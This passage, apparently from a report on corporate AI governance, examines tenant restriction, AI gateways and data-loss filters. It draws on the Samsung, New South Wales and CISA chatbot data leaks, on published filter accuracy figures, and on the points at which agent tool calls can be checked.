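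Suppose the insurer's logs show 300 employees using personal accounts on company laptops. Of these, 240 use ChatGPT or Claude and 60 use smaller services that don't support tenant restriction. If every laptop sends its traffic through the proxy and the proxy decrypts it, the insurer can stop the 240 from using their personal accounts while leaving its own ChatGPT and Claude workspaces open. To stop the other 60, it has to block the sites they use.

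Resellers are another gap, along with use without logging in and traffic that bypasses the proxy. If an employee uses a website that resells access to Claude, the proxy can add its line only to her request to the reseller. The reseller then contacts Anthropic from its own servers, with its own account and without the insurer's list. The same happens with a browser extension that sends text to its maker's servers first.

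Tenant restriction can also block legitimate work. A consultant may need to use a client's ChatGPT workspace, which is blocked until the administrator adds it to the list of permitted workspaces. Tenant restriction doesn't control what employees paste into a permitted workspace.

After turning on tenant restriction, the insurer would probably see almost no personal accounts in its logs for ChatGPT and Claude. It could then check how many of the 240 employees became active in the company's workspaces. If 150 did, the other 90 have either stopped using those services or moved somewhere the insurer can't see, and it would probably have to ask them to find out which. If many employers adopt tenant restriction, the share of users on personal accounts in Verizon's and Netskope's published data should also fall, whether those users have switched to company accounts or to their phones.

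## What known data leaks show about gateways

A few leaks with a detailed public record provide the best evidence of what happens when an employee sends confidential data through a personal AI account. In 2023, Samsung employees pasted source code into ChatGPT. In 2025, a temporary worker at an Australian flood-recovery agency uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' details, and the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reportedly uploaded contracting documents.

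In each case, an outside company received data that the employer wanted to keep in-house. That alone does not establish whether anyone else has seen the data.

### Disclosure and exposure

Confidential data is disclosed when it reaches an AI provider that the employer hasn't authorised to hold it, and exposed when it reaches someone else, such as another user, a thief or a journalist. If the claims analyst pastes a claimant's medical file into a private chatbot account, she discloses it as soon as she presses Enter, but it may not be exposed until years later, if at all.

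A gateway can prevent disclosure, but it can't control exposure once the provider has the text. Exposure then depends on how long the provider keeps the text, how well the provider protects it and what the provider uses it for.

Giving personal data to a chatbot can itself be a data breach, even if nobody outside the chatbot company sees it. By August 2024 the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had received several reports of employees giving chatbots the personal data of patients or customers. The regulator warned in *Caution* (2024) that this could give the chatbot company unauthorised access to the data.

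In 2023 many employers worried that a provider would train its models on their secrets. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that OpenAI said at the time it could use what people submitted to ChatGPT for training. A model trained on a text could repeat it to another user, but this is far from certain.

Conversations with AI tools can also be exposed through legal processes. Hartholt (2026) reports in *Ook ChatGPT-gesprekken van ambtenaren kunnen openbaar worden via Woo* that officials' conversations with ChatGPT or Copilot can become public under the Dutch freedom-of-information law, and that deleting them can have legal consequences. This presumably applies to approved tools as well. The law firm CMS describes a criminal case in Rotterdam in which investigators found, without needing OpenAI's help, text on a suspect's devices that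 showed he had used ChatGPT to draft a message to his lawyer. In June 2026 the examining magistrate, considering whether legal privilege protected the text, pointed out that an outside AI system stores what people type into it.

### Samsung, 2023

Samsung blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces until 11 March 2023, when its semiconductor division began to allow it. The division told staff to be careful and not to enter private information, but apparently added no other safeguard. Less than 20 days later, the company had identified three leaks, according to *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), a Korean magazine report that circulates in English as a machine translation.

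One employee pasted all the source code of a faulty program for downloading equipment measurements from a database into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with Naver Clova, a Korean app, and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes. If the app transcribed the recording on Naver's servers, a second outside company also received the contents of the meeting.

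Jeong doesn't say how Samsung found the leaks or whose accounts the employees used. A Samsung official told the magazine it was difficult to confirm an internal matter. Samsung later confirmed in a memo that engineers had accidentally leaked source code to ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg report that Carrier Management (2023) republished. Jeong also writes that the code became training data for an American company, but the article's facts show only that employees sent it. None of these reports describes another user receiving the code.

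Samsung first responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, which is about 1,000 English letters or 340 Korean characters. This rule is crude, but it doesn't require software that can recognise a secret. It stops an employee from pasting a meeting transcript into one question, but not a password, and an engineer could still send a 40-kilobyte source file in 40 pieces.

By early May, Samsung had banned generative AI on company computers, tablets and phones and on its internal networks. It could only ask employees not to enter company information into such tools on their own devices, and it warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. Samsung said the ban was temporary while it developed its own AI tools and ways to block uploads of sensitive data.

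Samsung's restrictions on outside AI services lasted, at least in part, until 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"* describes a trial with 2,500 employees in April and May that year. In June the consumer-products division gave its staff access to ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). Ten days after that report, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced company accounts for all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea, which would include its chip engineers.

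Samsung now has a contract with the provider, which is a real improvement over letting employees use a public chatbot with a warning notice. It is unclear from the announcements whether the company also filters what employees enter. The stated reasons for the change are productivity and a wider choice of tools, so the reversal isn't evidence that the ban had failed to prevent leaks.

### New South Wales, 2025

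The Resilient Homes Program in New South Wales helps people with flood-prone homes sell, rebuild or raise them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the state's Reconstruction Authority uploaded an Excel file of applicants' data to ChatGPT. The file had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. According to the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the file contained personal information about 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information, but no passport, tax or driver's licence numbers.

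Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, told a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that the contractor had downloaded the file from one of the programme's Salesforce systems and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, in breach of government IT policies. *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports that internal IT monitoring detected the file, but it doesn't give the date.

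The minister responsible, Janelle Saffin, said she was formally notified on 7 July, at least 114 days after the upload. The authority told the public on 6 October, at least 205 days after the upload. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* notes that that day was a public holiday.

In its first public statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the NSW Reconstruction Authority estimated that the leak might affect up to 3,000 people and said the delay was due to reviewing every row. The review can explain only part of the delay. At one minute a row, one person could read 12,000 rows in 200 hours, or five working weeks. Matching rows to people would take longer, but a team could share the work.

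Another reason Clarke gave was that the contractor at first handed over the wrong files, and the authority had to ask several times for the right ones. This suggests that the monitoring system recorded the upload without keeping a copy of the data. If the upload had passed through a gateway that stores the full text of requests, as Grab's does, an employer could have started counting the affected people at once.

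The authority commissioned an independent review of how it had identified and managed the breach. Its summary of the review calls for clearer decision-making structures, stronger policies and more regular data security checks, but doesn't explain what happened between March and October. Saffin told the hearing she had been advised that it took that long to work out which files were involved, and that this "wasn't satisfactory" to her.

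The NSW Reconstruction Authority reports no evidence that the data is publicly available or that a third party has accessed it. But in a statutory register entry dated 26 March 2026, it describes the time for which the information was available as "Ongoing". The two statements are compatible because the disclosure hasn't ended while the authority can't show that the data is gone from the account or from OpenAI's servers, but exposure to anyone else is only a possibility.

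Since the breach, the authority has added controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools. It has also limited manual downloads from its core systems. This may be more useful, because an employee who can't export 12,000 rows can't upload them from any device.

### CISA, 2025

CISA belongs to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees in 2025. Staff could use DHSChat, an internal chatbot that keeps what they type inside federal networks. Madhu Gottumukkala, who became CISA's acting director in May, asked for permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived, and received it.

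TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that four DHS officials told Politico in January 2026 that the acting cyber chief had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only". Security sensors detected the uploads in August and produced several automated alerts in the first week alone. Senior officials then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm, but the review's conclusion is not public.

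CISA's account differs. Its spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was short-term and limited. She said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception the agency gave some employees. She didn't describe the controls in the published parts of her statement.

IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* presents her statement as disproving the officials' timeline. Her statement contradicts the timeline if the uploads were in August. But both sides could be right about the dates if he uploaded the documents by mid-July and the alerts followed two or three weeks later, for example after a delayed scan of the logs. The timing matters for judging the control because an alert within seconds might let someone limit the damage, while one weeks later mostly helps investigators.

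Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent a letter asking Gottumukkala for the documents, the review's findings and the basis for his permission. Grassley also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. The published accounts don't show whether anyone had, and they don't identify anyone outside OpenAI who obtained the documents.

If the officials are right, the software detected the uploads but could not stop them, because the exception had removed the block. The agency could have made a narrower exception that let Gottumukkala open ChatGPT but still blocked documents that carry the marking, which is a fixed phrase and easier to recognise than most secrets. Exceptions tend to go to senior people, who are likely to handle more sensitive documents than the staff who remain blocked.

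### Where the controls failed

The public record allows a judgement on some of the four conditions for an effective control in each case.

| Condition | Samsung | New South Wales | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The use reached a control | Probably, since Samsung could soon limit the size of questions | At least partly, but monitoring may have caught only the download | Yes, according to officials |
| The control detected what mattered | Unknown | Yes, but the date is unknown | Yes, according to officials |
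| A rule acted on it | No sign of one beyond a written notice | A policy banned the upload, but nothing stopped it | Alerts only, because of the exception |
| Someone responded | Yes, within 20 days | Yes, but slowly | Yes, with an unknown result |

The third condition looks like the main failure in all three cases. This is fairly clear at Samsung and CISA, because both had a working block on ChatGPT and chose to lift it for the people concerned. In New South Wales the failure may have come earlier. If the contractor uploaded the file from a private laptop at home, no gateway rule could have stopped it. Tenant restriction would have blocked the personal account if the contractor used a managed laptop behind a proxy that decrypts traffic.

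Only the New South Wales worker used a tool without permission, though people often cite leaks like these as examples of shadow AI. The Samsung employees and CISA's acting director were allowed to use ChatGPT but gave it data they should have kept out. Finding and blocking unapproved tools would not have helped in either case. A gateway could have helped only by recognising the data itself, which is much harder.

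The cases give mixed support to the view that approved tools should come before restrictions. Samsung's leaks came within weeks of the company allowing access to a chatbot, but it was a public chatbot with no reported company contract. CISA's acting director had an approved chatbot and still wanted ChatGPT. One of the officials said the acting director had "forced CISA's hand". One senior official's preference is weak evidence of what most staff would do, but it shows that an approved tool won't satisfy everyone.

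### Why the record contains so few successes

There seems to be no comparably documented case of a gateway stopping a real leak. Kagan and Steinberger promote Cloudflare's product with the example of the junior engineer with the proprietary algorithm, a leak that DLP supposedly could have stopped. A real success would make a better advertisement, so its absence is a little surprising, but employers have good reasons to keep quiet about such successes.

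A blocked upload usually creates no duty to tell anyone. In New South Wales, public agencies must keep a register of the public notifications they issue about data breaches likely to cause serious harm. If software had blocked the spreadsheet, there would have been no breach to register. An employer would also gain little by announcing that its staff had tried to send out customers' records, and describing the block in detail could help others get around it.

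It is also hard to prove that a gateway has prevented leaks. Suppose the insurer's proxy blocks 1,000 uploads in a month, which a vendor could report as 1,000 blocked leaks. An investigator finds that 700 were harmless files blocked by mistake, and that in 200 other cases the employee photographed the document and used a phone instead. The proxy then prevented at most 100 disclosures, and nobody can say how many of those would have led to exposure.

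Leaks that no control detects are missing from the record as well. The public therefore hears mostly about disclosures that employers discovered but hadn't prevented. Suppose that of 100 attempted disclosures, gateways block 40, nobody notices 50 and employers discover the other 10 afterwards. Anyone who studies only those 10 will wrongly conclude that gateways never prevent anything and that employers always find out. The failure of prevention in all three cases therefore doesn't show how often gateways fail.

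Even leaks that employers discover don't always become public. The New South Wales authority had a legal duty to report. Samsung's case became public through a magazine and CISA's through officials who spoke to a reporter, and either could easily have stayed secret. Companies that lose trade secrets often have no duty to notify anyone, so public bodies and personal data are probably overrepresented among known leaks. Public bodies miss incidents too. The Dutch privacy regulator found that many cases of data misuse at municipalities go unreported because nobody recognises them as data breaches, according to the Dutch trade publication Security Management. Those cases didn't involve AI, but data pasted into a prompt is probably even easier to overlook.

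Famous cases can also appear in the record more than once. OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor that draws on news articles, is dated June 2026, but the leak happened in 2023, according to the entry's AI-generated summary. Anyone counting entries by date could mistake it for a new leak. The summary also mentions problems under the GDPR, the European privacy law, that aren't in Jeong's original report.

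Two other cases, both from the Netherlands, are much less well documented. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) says the city of Eindhoven reported a data leak after employees put personal data about residents and colleagues into public AI tools. Westhoeve attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience, and says its scope and impact are unclear. In February 2026, NL Times reported that an Eindhoven professor was facing criticism for sending student data to OpenAI through a tool he had built. A ​homemade tool like his may call the provider directly, so blocking the ChatGPT website wouldn't necessarily stop it.

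An employer can test its controls before a leak happens. The insurer could make up a file of 12,000 fictitious claimants and ask a few employees to try to upload it from the office, from home, through a personal account and under each exception it has granted. For each attempt, it could record whether the file got through, whether an alert fired and how long it took someone to call the employee. The test would take a few days' work and put no real claimant at risk.

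## How well filters recognise sensitive data in prompts

Samsung let its engineers use ChatGPT, so a gateway could have kept their source code out of it only by recognising the code in the prompt. DLP software has three main ways to recognise sensitive data: searching for fixed patterns, comparing the prompt with documents the company has registered, and using a trained model that takes the surrounding words into account. Many products combine them. *SafeGPT* (2026), a design for a company filter, checks patterns first because this takes less than a millisecond, and compares the prompt with internal documents last.

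### Patterns and checksums

Suppose the claims analyst pastes in an email that contains 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies publish for testing. A pattern rule notices 16 digits beginning with 4, as on a Visa card. It then applies the Luhn checksum, which most card numbers satisfy:

1. Double every second digit, starting with the first, and subtract 9 from any result above 9. Here the 4 becomes 8 and seven of the 1s become 2s, which add up to 22.
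2. Add the eight digits that were left alone. They come to 8, for a total of 30.
3. Accept the number if the total is divisible by 10, as 30 is.

If the last digit were a 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. Any single wrong digit makes a number fail, but a random number still passes one time in ten. An insurer whose claim references have 16 digits and begin with 4 would therefore get false alarms on about a tenth of them.

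The checksum also can't establish what a number is for. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that presents this same number as an order number. Many rule-based filters reduce false alarms by also requiring a word such as "card" or "payment" nearby. A checksum rule can also miss real card data, such as a card number with one digit mistyped or the last four digits of a card.

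Patterns work best on data with a fixed format, such as many of the passwords and access keys in source code. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) uses patterns to find possible keys and then a language model to discard the false ones. Patterns cannot show whether the surrounding code is confidential, because a company's secret algorithm uses the same programming language as a public tutorial.

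### Matching known documents

The company can register the algorithm in advance so that the software recognises it. The software cuts each confidential file into short overlapping pieces and stores a fingerprint of each piece, a number calculated from the text. It fingerprints every prompt in the same way and counts the matches. This method doesn't depend on why a file is secret, so it could have caught Samsung's code if someone had registered the files.

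The method fails on text that nobody has registered, such as the minutes of this morning's meeting. It also fails on reworded text. If the analyst summarises a confidential plan to stop insuring homes in two flood-prone counties, her summary may share hardly any phrases with the original. *SafeGPT* compares meaning instead of wording, which should catch more summaries but probably also flag more harmless questions about flood insurance.

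Images are difficult for all of these methods because the software must first extract any text. This works fairly well for a screenshot of a letter, but an engineering drawing may be highly confidential and contain almost no words.

### Models that use context

A trained model can use the rest of the sentence to decide whether a number is a phone number or a part number. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run on a laptop, labels each token as one of eight kinds of sensitive data or as none of them. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the developers' tests of how much the filter's recall, the share of sensitive items it finds, depends on clues such as "my home number is".

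| Position of the clue | Recall for phone numbers | Recall for all types |
|---|---|---|
| Before the item | 92% | 86% |
| After the item | 57% | 71% |
| No clue | 32% | 58% |

An analyst who copies a column of phone numbers from a spreadsheet without its heading accidentally removes the clue that helps a filter recognise them. Unusual formatting also makes sensitive data harder to recognise. Recall was 67% when digits were written as words and 63% when items contained odd spaces.

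None of the eight labels covers business plans or proprietary code. For those, an employer can write a description of what it considers secret and give it to a general language model. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) uses a 106-line policy in ordinary language, and the model answers "allow", "block" or "review". The insurer could add a line about unannounced changes to its cover without retraining the model.

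This is the most promising method for secrets with no fixed form, but the model needs information about what the company has announced. "We will raise premiums by 8% in May", for example, is secret only until the company announces it. Many confidential documents also carry no label. Park and colleagues define their confidential test prompts partly by restriction markings, and their policy tells the model to block prompts with Korean markings, which makes the task easier than it would be with an unmarked email.

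### How PayPal's gateway treats a match

PayPal's gateway detects sensitive data using pattern rules and a model that PayPal trained for the purpose. Both run inside the company, so no outside provider receives a prompt before it is checked. When the gateway finds sensitive data, it can block the request, mask or remove the data, or replace each item with a realistic substitute in the same format. If it uses substitutes, it keeps the original values for the duration of the request and puts them back into the answer.

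Sasidharan and colleagues point out that redaction can spoil a task, since a model can't apply an age rule to a masked date. Here is an invented prompt from the insurer that shows this, along with a problem that substitutes can cause:

"We cover this operation only if the claimant was under 70 when the policy began. Margaret Hale was born on 14 March 1953. Her policy began on 1 June 2022. Is she covered?"

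| Treatment | What the provider receives about her | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Margaret Hale, 14 March 1953, 1 June 2022 | Yes, she was 69 |
| Redaction | [NAME], [DATE], [DATE] | Impossible to say |
| Careless substitution | Joan Price, 2 May 1949, 1 June 2022 | No, she was 73 |

The last answer is the most dangerous because the gateway changes "Joan Price" back to "Margaret Hale", and the analyst reads a confident refusal based on a substitute date of birth. Moving both dates by the same number of days would have kept the age at 69. Sasidharan and colleagues recommend substitutes for conversational uses, where the exact values often matter less, but don't discuss how the gateway chooses dates.

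In this case the analyst could write that the claimant was 69 and leave out her name and birthday. This is harder for software. In *PII-Bench* (2025), models were much worse at telling which personal data a question needs than at finding the data. *CAPID* (2026) found that masking only the irrelevant items kept answers more useful than masking everything.

PayPal's engineers write that their filter "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing that no sensitive value is ever sent", and they treat it as an addition to data classification and contracts with providers. They publish no accuracy figures, so any estimate of its accuracy has to come from tests of other filters.

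### Measured accuracy

Most of the best published results come from developers testing their own filters. Hsu and Berlin of Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested the company's new detector for 12 kinds of identifier. They first adjusted it so that, for each kind, it raised a false alarm on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real ChatGPT conversations, then measured its recall on synthetic text. OpenAI tested its Privacy Filter on synthetic personal data and on code containing passwords and keys. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested that model on 32 collections of text.

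| Detector and material | Recall | False alarms | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, card numbers | 98% | At most 0.1% of real chats | Its developers |
| Privacy Filter, personal data in six languages | 98% | 6% of flagged text | Its developers |
| Privacy Filter, passwords and keys in code | 97% | 25% of flagged text | Its developers |
| Privacy Filter, medical questions | 82% | 68% of flagged items | Uppala |
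| Privacy Filter, financial documents in English | 49% | 36% of flagged items | Uppala |
| PolicyGuard, coding prompts | 96% | 3% of harmless prompts | Its developers |

The false-alarm column mixes two measures. Cisco and PolicyGuard report the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags, while the other rows give the share of flags that are wrong. Uppala tells engineers to expect "false-positive rates of 40–55%", meaning that about half of the flags are wrong. An insurer that misread this as the share of harmless prompts flagged would expect its filter to flag about half of them.

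The gap between OpenAI's results and the outside ones has several causes. Uppala counted an item as found only if the filter marked exactly the right characters, while OpenAI's headline figures give credit for each correct token. The medical collection also labels only details about the person asking, so when the filter correctly finds a doctor's name, that counts as a false alarm. But the filter also did poorly on that collection in OpenAI's own tests, where its recall before extra training was 80% and 59% of the text it flagged was wrong. After training on a tenth of the collection's training examples, recall rose to 96% and the share of wrong flags fell to 4%. Adapting a filter to an employer's own documents can therefore make it much more accurate, and relying on the developer's published figures is risky.

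*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports much weaker results from another small test. The Privacy Filter's recall was 63%, even though the 100 examples were supplied with the filter. Dates caused 45% of the false alarms.

The definition of sensitive data can matter more than the choice of filter. On a test with text in eight languages, Hsu and Berlin measured the Cisco detector's recall for social security numbers at 92% with their own labels and 24% with the test's original ones. The detector's output was the same both times, and each score is correct for the labels used. The original labels often marked a string of digits as an identifier when nothing in the sentence suggested it, and the detector is built to ignore such strings.

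*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the software company ServiceNow who sell none of the filters, gives some idea of how the methods compare. It tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. On the most sensitive items, such as health details, religion and criminal records, Presidio, a widely used open-source filter that relies heavily on rules, had 7% recall. The Privacy Filter reached 57%, GPT-4.1 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 77%. For partial mentions, such as the last four digits of an identity number, Presidio found 2% and Claude 84%.

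Those results favour language models, but using a hosted one as the filter means sending the prompt to an outside company before deciding whether it may leave the insurer. The insurer would need to run a model on its own servers or use a provider it already trusts with the data.

Presidio's recall also varies. It was high in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), but Presidio mistook ordinary numbers in maths lessons for personal identifiers. Language models with suitable instructions had similar recall and up to 90% fewer false alarms. Presidio might well raise similar false alarms in a claims department, where prompts are full of policy numbers, dates and sums of money.

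Park and colleagues come closest to testing whole prompts of the kind a gateway receives. They set aside 927 prompts until they had finished the policy, and the filter stopped 355 of the 368 it should have stopped (96%). Some of those were attempts to manipulate the filter, so the result doesn't measure leak detection alone. The same policy worked much worse with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which stopped 64% of the prompts it should have stopped and 15% of the harmless ones. None of the tests measured recall on prompts that employees had actually sent.

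### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a filter with good test results can produce mostly false alarms, because sensitive prompts are usually a small minority. In an example with invented numbers, employees send 100,000 prompts through the insurer's gateway, and 500 contain sensitive data. The filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it flags 450 prompts correctly and 1,990 by mistake.

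| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 alarms, or about 18%, are correct. The filter rarely flags a harmless prompt, but there are 199 harmless prompts for every sensitive one.

This is why the share of correct alarms in a balanced test doesn't predict the share in an office. In the PolicyGuard test, 40% of the prompts were bad, and about 95% of the alarms were correct. If the same filter had the same detection and false-alarm rates on the insurer's prompts, only about 14% of its alarms would be correct.

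Improving recall so that the filter caught all 500 sensitive prompts would raise the share of correct alarms only from 18% to 20%, while cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.1% of harmless prompts would raise it to 82%. Cisco's limit of 0.1% is therefore a sensible target, but it applies to each kind of identifier separately. With 12 kinds, the total could reach 1.2%, or almost 1,200 false alarms in this example.

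Suppose a filter catches 450 of the 500 sensitive prompts that pass through the gateway, a measured recall of 90%. If employees send another 500 from phones and private laptops that bypass the gateway, the measured recall doesn't change, but the filter catches only 45% of all sensitive prompts. A perfect filter would catch only half.

### Blocking, warning and review

If the insurer blocks every flagged prompt, it stops 450 disclosures and interrupts harmless work 1,990 times. That is an average of about two wrongful blocks for each of its 1,000 employees, but the claims department would get far more than its share because its ordinary work looks most like a leak. Its employees also have the most sensitive files to take elsewhere. Automatic blocking makes most sense for rules that are rarely wrong and guard against serious disclosures, such as those that detect a valid card number next to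 the word "card" or a long match with a registered file.

A warning suits doubtful cases better. The analyst can see whether the filter has found a bank card or a claim reference, and she can remove a name before sending the prompt. In the interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, many leaders said that employees didn't know what counted as sensitive when they used AI, so employees could also learn from a warning that names the problem. A warning won't stop anyone who has decided to send the data. And if four warnings in five are wrong, people will learn to click through them, as Wealthsimple's staff learned to ignore its reminders about ChatGPT.

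If security staff spend two minutes reviewing each alarm, 2,440 alarms take 81 hours, including 66 hours on harmless prompts. If the gateway has already sent the prompt, the reviewer can only respond to a disclosure. If it holds the prompt until a reviewer is free, the employee may give up and use the model on their phone. Reviewers also need a stored copy of the prompt, which creates another risk.

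A second, slower filter can do much of this work. Hsu and Berlin suggest running a small model on all traffic and more demanding checks only on what it flags. If the second check dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms and kept all the true ones, 649 alarms would remain and 69% of them would be correct. PolicyGuard's typical delay of about two-thirds of a second would be acceptable for the 2,440 flagged prompts but harder to justify for all 100,000, since PayPal's gateway adds a median of 4 milliseconds without a content check.

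### What 223 incidents a month means

Netskope reports, from customers' traffic between October 2024 and October 2025, that the average organisation had 223 incidents a month in which users sent sensitive data to AI apps against company policy. About 3% of AI users were responsible. The most affected quarter of organisations averaged 2,100 incidents a month.

This is good evidence that DLP rules fire often and that a few employees account for most of the alarms. An employer could therefore talk to those employees before buying a stricter filter.

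Netskope's figure of 223 incidents isn't a count of leaks. Netskope doesn't publish the share of incidents that a person confirmed, or the filter's recall. The published data would fit a filter that was right in only 18% of its alarms, as in the invented example, in which case about 40 of the 223 incidents would be real. They would also fit a filter that raised no false alarms but missed half of the sensitive prompts, in which case there would be 446 sensitive prompts.

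The count also depends on each employer's rules. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI apps, so similar behaviour there might produce no incidents. Source code made up 42% of the violations, but software can detect code much more easily than it can determine whether the code is secret. Under a rule against sending any code, a harmless ten-line example would count as a violation just as a proprietary algorithm would.

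Incidents doubled in a year while prompts grew sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, so incidents per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope takes the slower growth in incidents as a sign that many organisations fail to detect violations. That is plausible, but employees may also have become more careful, or the new prompts may have been more routine.

Netskope's newer report, from July 2026, gives 69 violations a week, or roughly 300 a month, up from 44 a week a year earlier. It defines a violation as an attempt to send data against policy, so the total can include prompts that a filter blocked. The total also includes confidential data sent to an unapproved service, so sending the same contract might be a violation with one chatbot and permitted with another. *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging* (Lagonsin, 2026) notes that the data cover only some of the company's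 customers.

An employer can estimate fairly well what share of its own filter's alarms are right by checking a random 200 of them. Finding the misses takes longer. In the invented example, a reviewer would have to read nearly 2,000 unflagged prompts to find a sensitive one. The upload test with fictitious claimants is a quicker way to estimate recall, provided that the made-up files resemble the insurer's real ones and include summaries and screenshots.

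## What a gateway can and cannot control when agents use tools

A prompt filter checks only the text being sent to a model. Agents also open files, run commands and change records, so even a perfect filter wouldn't stop an agent from closing the wrong claim. To control such actions, the insurer needs a check at the point where a program carries them out.

### How a model uses a tool

A language model can't open a file or change a record itself. It can only produce text, including tool calls, which are requests for a program to perform an action. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a paper on the risks of open-source MCP servers, describes the loop that results. For the claims analyst, it might go like this:

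1. She asks her agent whether a claimant has been paid. The agent program sends her question to the model with a list of the available tools, what each one does and which arguments it takes.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to look up a particular claim number.
3. The agent program carries out the call or passes it to another program that does.
4. The agent program includes the result in its next request to the model, which proposes another call or writes an answer.

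A model API gateway carries the messages in steps 1, 2 and 4, but the action happens in step 3, so the agent has already read the record by the time the result reaches the gateway.

The gateway can still prevent some harm. If the agent has read a claimant's medical file, its next request to the model contains the text, and a data filter can stop that text from reaching the model provider. The filter does not stop the agent from attaching the file to an email.

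In principle, a gateway could also hold the model's reply and remove a dangerous tool call before the agent receives it. Sasidharan and colleagues don't describe PayPal's gateway doing this, and by default it streams replies without waiting for the service that makes access decisions. The text of a call may also not be enough to judge whether the call is dangerous, since a call to run a script named "cleanup" doesn't show what the script deletes.

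PayPal's gateway finds waste by comparing the tools an agent lists in its messages to the model with those the model calls. It then shows users which MCP servers they keep loading but never use. A security team could use the same lists to find tools that run entirely on a laptop, because the agent has to send the model their descriptions too. This works only for agents that call their model through the gateway.

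### Remote and local MCP servers

Under MCP, the program the employee uses, such as Claude Desktop, connects to one or more servers (*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, 2026). Each server lists its tools and carries out calls to them.

A remote server receives calls over HTTP, so a gateway can sit between it and the agent. A local server usually exchanges messages with the agent through standard input and output, which pass text between programs on the same machine. Those messages never reach a network, so a gateway can't carry them.

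Some products can run either locally or remotely. In 2025, for example, PayPal offered merchants both options for an MCP server that handled tasks such as payments and refunds (Tavakoli, 2025, *Additional Tools in PayPal’s Agent Toolkit and MCP Server*). An employer that relies on a gateway should choose the remote option where it can. This is becoming easier, since *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes MCP as having grown from mostly local integrations to include remote ones.

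If a local server contacts an outside system, a web proxy can carry that connection. But the proxy receives an ordinary request, for example to a ticketing service, which may look the same as one the analyst made by hand.

### One agent, three actions

Suppose a claimant complains that her payment hasn't arrived, and the analyst asks the agent to investigate. The agent reads the claimant's record through a remote MCP server. It then runs a command on the laptop to search a downloaded bank file for the payment. Finally, it updates the support ticket through another remote server.

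The insurer has a model API gateway, an MCP gateway, a web proxy that decrypts traffic and a hook on the laptop. A hook is a check that some coding agents run before each tool call. The last row of the table shows another way the agent could update the ticket, using a command and the analyst's saved login.

| Action | Model API gateway | MCP gateway | Web proxy | Hook on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
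| Read the record | Sees the proposal and result; can't stop the read | Sees the call; can stop it | Sees the call if it takes this route; can stop it | Sees the call; can stop it |
| Search the bank file | Sees the proposal and result; can't stop the search | Nothing | Nothing | Sees the command; can stop it |
| Update the ticket through MCP | Sees the proposal and result; can't stop the update | Sees the call; can stop it | Sees the call if it takes this route; can stop it | Sees the call; can stop it |
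| Update the ticket with a command and a saved login | Sees the proposal and result; can't stop the update | Nothing | Sees the request to the ticket system; can stop it | Sees the command; can stop it |

The hook can monitor the most activity here, but only in agents that support hooks, and a home-made script has none unless its author adds one. The ticket system can also refuse an update, whichever way it arrives. But if the agent uses the saved login, the ticket system may be unable to distinguish it from the analyst.

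### What a tool gateway checks

PayPal's MCP Hub puts many MCP servers behind one address. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) reports 55,314 tool calls through the Hub in 24 hours. The Hub offers more than 2,000 tools from more than 100 servers (elsewhere the paper says more than 200). An administrator must approve a server before agents can find its tools. The Hub registers each server by its web address and supports only remote connections, so local servers are outside its control.

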